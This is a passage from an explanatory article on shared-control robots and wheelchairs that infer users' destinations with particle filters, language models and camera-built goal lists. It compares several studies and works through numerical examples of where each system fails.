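Reddy and colleagues ran similar tests of the helper alone. In Lunar Lander, it rarely found the landing site without a pilot, so it had no strong tendency to fly there. The drone helper, by contrast, landed off the pad or flew out of bounds less often alone than with a person at the controls, as one would expect from a helper that earned points for approaching the pad.

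The error would also depend on the window's position. A helper that copied the nearest expert command would barely disturb a user whose window was beside the door. By the formula above, the error would be largest with the window at −5, midway between the door and the desk, where the nearest expert command is 35 degrees away.

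## Systems that build the list of goals from what the camera sees

Other systems build the list of goals from camera images while the wheelchair is in use. Nobody has to enter the window in advance, because the software can add it when it comes into view.

Many of these systems use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and can name and reason about the objects in the images without a fixed list of categories. Tang and colleagues' chair could recognize ten kinds of object, but a vision-language model can also recognize others, such as a piano or a fish tank.

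These systems usually work in four steps. The software describes the scene, as a list of objects or as a marked-up image. A model proposes things the user might want to do there. The software compares these proposals with the user's steering. It then either helps with the best match or asks the user to confirm it.

The studies of this procedure used robot arms, in one case mounted on a wheeled base. The recent wheelchair work, described below, uses other methods.

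### Goals as particles

A particle filter estimates something hidden by keeping a limited set of guesses, called particles, each with a weight. For example, a robot that doesn't know where it is can start with a thousand guesses scattered over its map. The filter repeatedly uses an observation model to raise the weights of the guesses that fit the latest measurement, and a transition model to produce the next set of guesses from the current one.

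In Fu and colleagues' system, each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven", and its weight is the robot's belief in it. Bayes' rule updates the weights in the usual way, and the transition model $f$ proposes a new candidate goal set:

$$G_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid s_t, G_t, w_t)$$

The function $f$ builds each new set of goals from the situation, the old set and its weights $w_t$. Ordinary shared control is the special case in which $f$ runs only once, at the start. When $f$ runs repeatedly, a destination missing from one set may appear in the next.

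The transition model is a large language model that takes text as input, so an object detector first turns the camera images into sentences that give each object's name, position and orientation. The language model uses these sentences and the goals the user has already completed or rejected to propose new goals, each consisting of an action and an object. For example, after the user has opened the oven, the new goals might include putting food in it.

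To decide how many goals to keep, the software runs the language model many times in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then goes through the answers until their estimated coverage reaches 95 percent:

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers so far, and $n_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. Coverage is the estimated chance that one more answer would repeat an earlier goal.

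Suppose a wheelchair used this method in the room with the window. The first answer is "go to the bookcase", and no later answer repeats it, so coverage cannot reach 95 percent before the twentieth answer. Of the other 19 answers, nine are for the door, seven for the desk and three for the window. The software stops, drops the bookcase because it came up only once, and starts with beliefs of 47 percent for the door, 37 percent for the desk and 16 percent for the window.

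The user steers toward the window at +10, as before. With the scoring rule from the window example, the belief in the door never rises above 61 percent. On the ninth reading, the belief in the window passes 80 percent, the level at which Fu and colleagues' robot starts to help.

A user who wanted the bookcase would not find it on the list, because dropping one-off answers removes unusual destinations as well as nonsense. If the model names a place in one answer out of 50, that place has a 6 percent chance of coming up at least twice in a batch of 20. The formula can also end the sampling much sooner. If the first two answers both name the door, coverage is 100 percent and the door is the only goal, so a wheelchair would need to collect a minimum number of answers.

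### When no proposal fits

Fu and colleagues account for cases where the language model has missed the user's goal. If, for every proposed goal, the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the help the robot would give, the robot returns full control to the user. The language model receives this information before it next proposes goals.

The check is loose. If the list held just the door at +30 and the desk at −40, only pushes roughly backwards would fail. A push towards the unlisted window would pass and, with nine answers for the door and seven for the desk, would immediately raise the belief in the door to 85 percent.

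The robot's small share of control, 0.1 to the user's 0.9, protects the user. The chair would head for +12 degrees instead of +10, so after three metres it would be only 10 centimetres off the line to the window. The software also caps every weight at 95 percent, so a few contrary inputs can change its guess.

The same setting would give little help to someone who can hardly steer. Under the blending formula, if the user let go of the joystick, the chair would move towards its goal at a tenth of the planner's speed.

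### Twelve people and an empty skill library

A robot also needs a way to help with the goals it proposes. Fu and colleagues' robot has a library of skills, which are short programs that the language model writes from basic functions such as moving the hand to a given position. If the library has no skill for a goal, the robot assumes a straight line to the object. It also records how the user completes the task and reduces the recording to a few waypoints. The language model then uses these as an example for writing the missing skill.

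Twelve people tested the system with a joystick and a robot arm at a table. Each of the three scenes had several objects and tasks, and the robot was not told what the tasks were. It had suitable skills for the first two scenes but none for the third. Participants also steered the arm without assistance and used two other systems, Casper (described below) and SAPS. In SAPS, the user speaks the goal, and a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, helps carry it out.

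In the third scene, people had to steer through the whole task the first time. By the third time, every attempt succeeded within the 90-second limit, and people steered for less of the task. SAPS succeeded about two thirds of the time. The new system's success rates and times were similar to those of steering alone, so its benefit was that people steered less. Eleven of the twelve participants liked the new system best.

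Participants repeated the third scene only with the new system, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also put printed markers on the objects to keep recognition errors from affecting the comparison. The system can run without markers, but the study measured how well it chose among objects it had already identified correctly.

### Casper asks first

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that waits for permission before acting, tested on a two-armed wheeled robot in a public building. While the user steers, one vision-language model writes a multiple-choice list of possible tasks, and another picks the task that best fits the recent camera images. The software draws an arrow on these images to show how the robot's hand is moving.

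The software runs this choice several times in parallel. If enough runs agree, a recorded voice suggests the task, and the user accepts or rejects it by pressing a key. If the user accepts, the robot does the whole task by itself. If not, the user keeps steering, and the software uses the rejection as evidence for its next guess.

The second model's written instructions state the closed-world assumption directly: "You should only choose from the list of task choices provided!" Agreement between the runs therefore has the same weakness as beliefs that add up to one. If the window is missing from the choices, every run may pick the door. A mistake affects the user less than it does with blending, however, because the robot does nothing until the user agrees. The interruption wastes time, but the robot does not oppose the user's commands.

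In Liu and colleagues' own study, 13 able-bodied people completed 76 percent of tasks by steering alone and 89 percent with Casper, and their average time fell from 256 to 219 seconds. Two older methods of inferring the target reached 40 and 45 percent.

Casper did worse in Fu and colleagues' study, where participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". It was slower still in the third scene, where it could still infer new goals but could not add skills for them. It has a fixed library of eight skills, and its developers left learning new ones to future work.

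The two studies used different robots and tasks, and Fu and colleagues ran Casper on the AI model GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o. As with SARI and CASA, the team behind the newer system ran the comparison. The results do support the narrower claim that a system able to propose any goal can still be useless for most of them.

Five of Casper's eight skills would be useful on a wheelchair with a robotic arm: driving to a landmark, driving up to an object, pushing a door open, pressing a button and tapping an access card.

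### Goals without names

VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), the system that Belsare and colleagues compared with an incomplete list of goals, uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A detector counts the objects in view. The software ignores the detector's labels, because a robot does not need to name an object just to reach it. It divides the three-dimensional image into as many clusters of points as the detector counted objects, and treats the centre of each cluster as a possible goal. It can update these goals as objects come and go, but it relies on the count being right.

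In the task whose target was missing from the list, people needed significantly less time and effort with VOSA than with the list (p < 0.001), and their frustration rating fell to 2.1 out of 7. Still, 38 percent preferred to steer alone. When the list was complete, task times with VOSA were within about 10 percent of those with the list.

VOSA's software deletes the table and the walls before it looks for clusters, and the researchers manually entered the places where objects could be put. VOSA therefore builds its list of objects to pick up from what the camera sees, but its list of places to put them is fixed, and a wheelchair's destinations are mostly places.

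*GUIDER* describes software that marks the regions a robot's gripper could grasp, such as the handle of a water jug, instead of whole objects. In all 20 steps tested, from tasks such as making tea and fetching medicine, the candidates included the right target. The software identified it after an average of 3.7 seconds, about 50 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. The tests replayed recordings of one operator who had no assistance and watched the arm through cameras, which may explain part of the long lead.

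A wheelchair version of *GUIDER* could mark the places where the chair fits and can stop, whatever they are called. It would have to be faster, because *GUIDER* took 4.9 seconds to find its candidates. In that time, the Sydney chair would travel about four metres at its assisted speed on clear stretches.

### The right goal and no way to help

Most shared control gives the robot more control as it becomes surer of the goal, on the assumption that it can then do the job. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, measure the two things separately. A vision-language model rates a fixed set of instructions, which gives a confidence $p$ in the goal. A vision-language-action model then plans the movement several times from the same images. If the plans are smooth and close together, the capability confidence $q$ is high. The robot's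 share of control is

$$\sigma\big(5\,(p\,q - 0.4) - \delta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0, when the user's and the robot's commands point the same way, to 1, when they are opposed. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure of the goal but its plans are scattered, so that $q$ is 0.1. If the commands agree, its share is 0.18. Without $q$ in the formula, it would be 0.94.

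Twelve people used a small robot arm to place and stack blocks. They succeeded in 92 percent of trials with this method, 83 percent when steering without assistance, and 44 percent when only confidence in the goal determined the robot's share of control. With objects that were absent from the training data, the success rates were 83, 71 and 25 percent, respectively. Everyone steered without assistance first, so practice gave the assisted methods some advantage.

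The method guards against clumsy help, but not against help toward the wrong place when the user's destination is missing from the list. If the user wants to reach the window and the chair infers the door, it may still have an excellent plan for reaching the door. With $p$ at 0.95 and $q$ at 0.9, the chair's share of control would be 0.90 while the user steered 20 degrees to the left of the door, and still 0.78 if the user pushed in the opposite direction.

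Du and colleagues also found that the top-ranked goal can keep changing as the view shifts or the user's hand moves. In one recording it switched 24 times. They smoothed the estimates by assuming a 10 percent chance of a new goal at each step, the same figure that Jain and Argall used, which reduced the switches in that recording to two. Across the test data, the rate of wrong switches fell from 3.84 to 1.05 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 79 percent. The smoothing can delay the response when the user does change their mind.

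Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assistron* that robots often identify the task correctly but fail when they grasp or release something. In their system, the user says the goal aloud, the robot makes the long movements, and the user takes over with a joystick to grasp or release the object. A wheelchair working this way would drive itself to a desk and leave the user to steer the last half metre, where many users most need help.

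A user can speak a goal that isn't on a list, but Belsare and colleagues point out that many disabled users cannot use speech to control a robot. *I See What You Want* (2026) tries to remove the need for speech. A model uses recent camera images to write a description of the operator's goal, which the robot follows as an instruction. Because the goal isn't chosen from a list, it can't be missing from one, but the description can still be wrong.

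In a wheelchair trial, researchers could separate these failures by recording whether the destination was on the list of candidate goals, whether the system rated it the most likely goal, and whether the help then worked. If a user never reaches the window because the model did not propose it, the chair needs better proposals, but these will not help if the model proposed the window and the chair could not fit past the table. *VLAN* (2026), a test of AI models that give route guidance, found that good guidance for wheelchair users depends on judging width, clearance and the ground surface, not just on describing the route well.

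### A wheelchair that predicts its own path

In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a camera and a small computer on a commercial powered wheelchair and let it drive itself along city sidewalks. Ten times a second, a neural network uses the camera's view to predict the path for the next three seconds. The network receives no destination, map or planned route.

The network first learned from 170 hours of delivery-robot video, which the researchers altered to match the wheelchair's camera and the way it moves. It then learned from about three hours of wheelchair driving. The last stage adapts it to one user, who can take over with the joystick at any time. Because people react late, the software looks back at the four seconds before each takeover and computes a path that would have led smoothly into the user's correction. Training then makes the network favor that path over the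 one it had predicted. One user supplied 1,117 takeovers, about half an hour of steering in total.

| Route | Chair's share of driving time, before adapting | After | Metres between takeovers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.6 km | 91.8% | 93.4%, 95.1% | 29 | 57, 55 |
| B, 1.9 km | not recorded | 86.8% | not recorded | 23 |
| C, 2.8 km | 70.6% | 73.5% | 21 | 22 |

On route A, adapting the network to the user cut takeovers from 55 to 28, or about one a minute, in the first of the two later drives. On route C it made almost no difference, and the user still took over about every 23 seconds. Huang and colleagues tested the chair with a single user, so it is unclear how well it would adapt to anyone else.

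ChairNav can follow a sidewalk without a goal, but it cannot find out where the user is going, so the user has to steer into the right street at a junction. On route A, the user also drove by hand at a crossing, where they had to operate the signal, and at a U-turn. The researchers excluded takeovers at intersections, detours and stops of more than five seconds from the training data so that the system would not learn, for example, a general preference for left turns from a user turning left towards the chemist's.

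The user can take over and drive to a shop window that is not on any list of goals, but control returns to the network as soon as the joystick springs back to the centre. To stay there, the user would have to switch off the automatic driving. Like the learned helpers, this chair has a goal that is implicit in its recordings, which is to keep going along the sidewalk.

Two other wheelchair projects from 2026 have a person supply the goal instead of fixing the options in advance. In *Universal Navigation Interface* (2026), the goal is a picture, so it can be any place that someone can photograph, even one without a name. In the wheelchair test, which was about safety, the researchers placed the goal beyond a kerb, a staircase or a ramp and checked whether extra training made the chair stop where it should. At the kerb, it stopped in three of four runs and only slowed down in the other.

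In *Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities*, Guo and Shi (2026) describe SWee, a prototype that takes goals in ordinary language. They note that chairs in service, such as WHILL's, mostly keep to predefined destinations and do not handle requests like "go to the orange chair next to the door." They call SWee exploratory, and it is not yet a completed clinical deployment.

### What a camera-based list can still miss

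A window is an easy goal for these systems because it is a large object with an ordinary name. A patch of sunlight on the floor or the one spot in the lounge out of the draught is harder. Fu and colleagues write every goal as an action and an object, and Casper does much the same, so a bare piece of floor doesn't fit naturally into the list.

Naming the object may not settle where the chair should stop or which way it should face. Someone who wants to look out of a window should face it, while someone who wants light for reading may prefer to have it behind them. Guo and Shi make a similar point about hospitals, where users often need a particular position near an object as well as a route to the room.

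Places out of view are missing from the list until the camera turns towards them. If the bookcase is behind the chair and the user starts to turn left to reach it, the list at first holds only what is in front, and the system counts the input as evidence for the desk on the left. A system that refreshes its list can recover once the bookcase appears, and one that remembered objects from earlier in the day might avoid the mistake. Any camera has trouble with destinations in the next room. *GUIDER* also discards everything more than a metre away, which suits an arm but would leave a wheelchair with almost no destinations.

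A language model proposes what people usually do in a place, which often helps but can fail when the user has a reason that only they know. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, and the pot is the sensible guess even though the laptop is closer. The same reasoning works against a user who drives up to the sink to look at the bird table outside, or who stops in an empty corridor because a friend is due. Casper also instructs the model to rule out tasks the robot has already done, which is a problem for anyone who goes back to the kitchen for something they forgot.

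*Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (2025) proposes adding a written statement of the operator's mission to *GUIDER*, so that a model can give more weight to the objects and places relevant to that mission. A wheelchair user could similarly state that they are waiting for a taxi, and the system would move the front window up the list. They would have to update the statement whenever their plans changed, because the old one would lower the new destination's rank.
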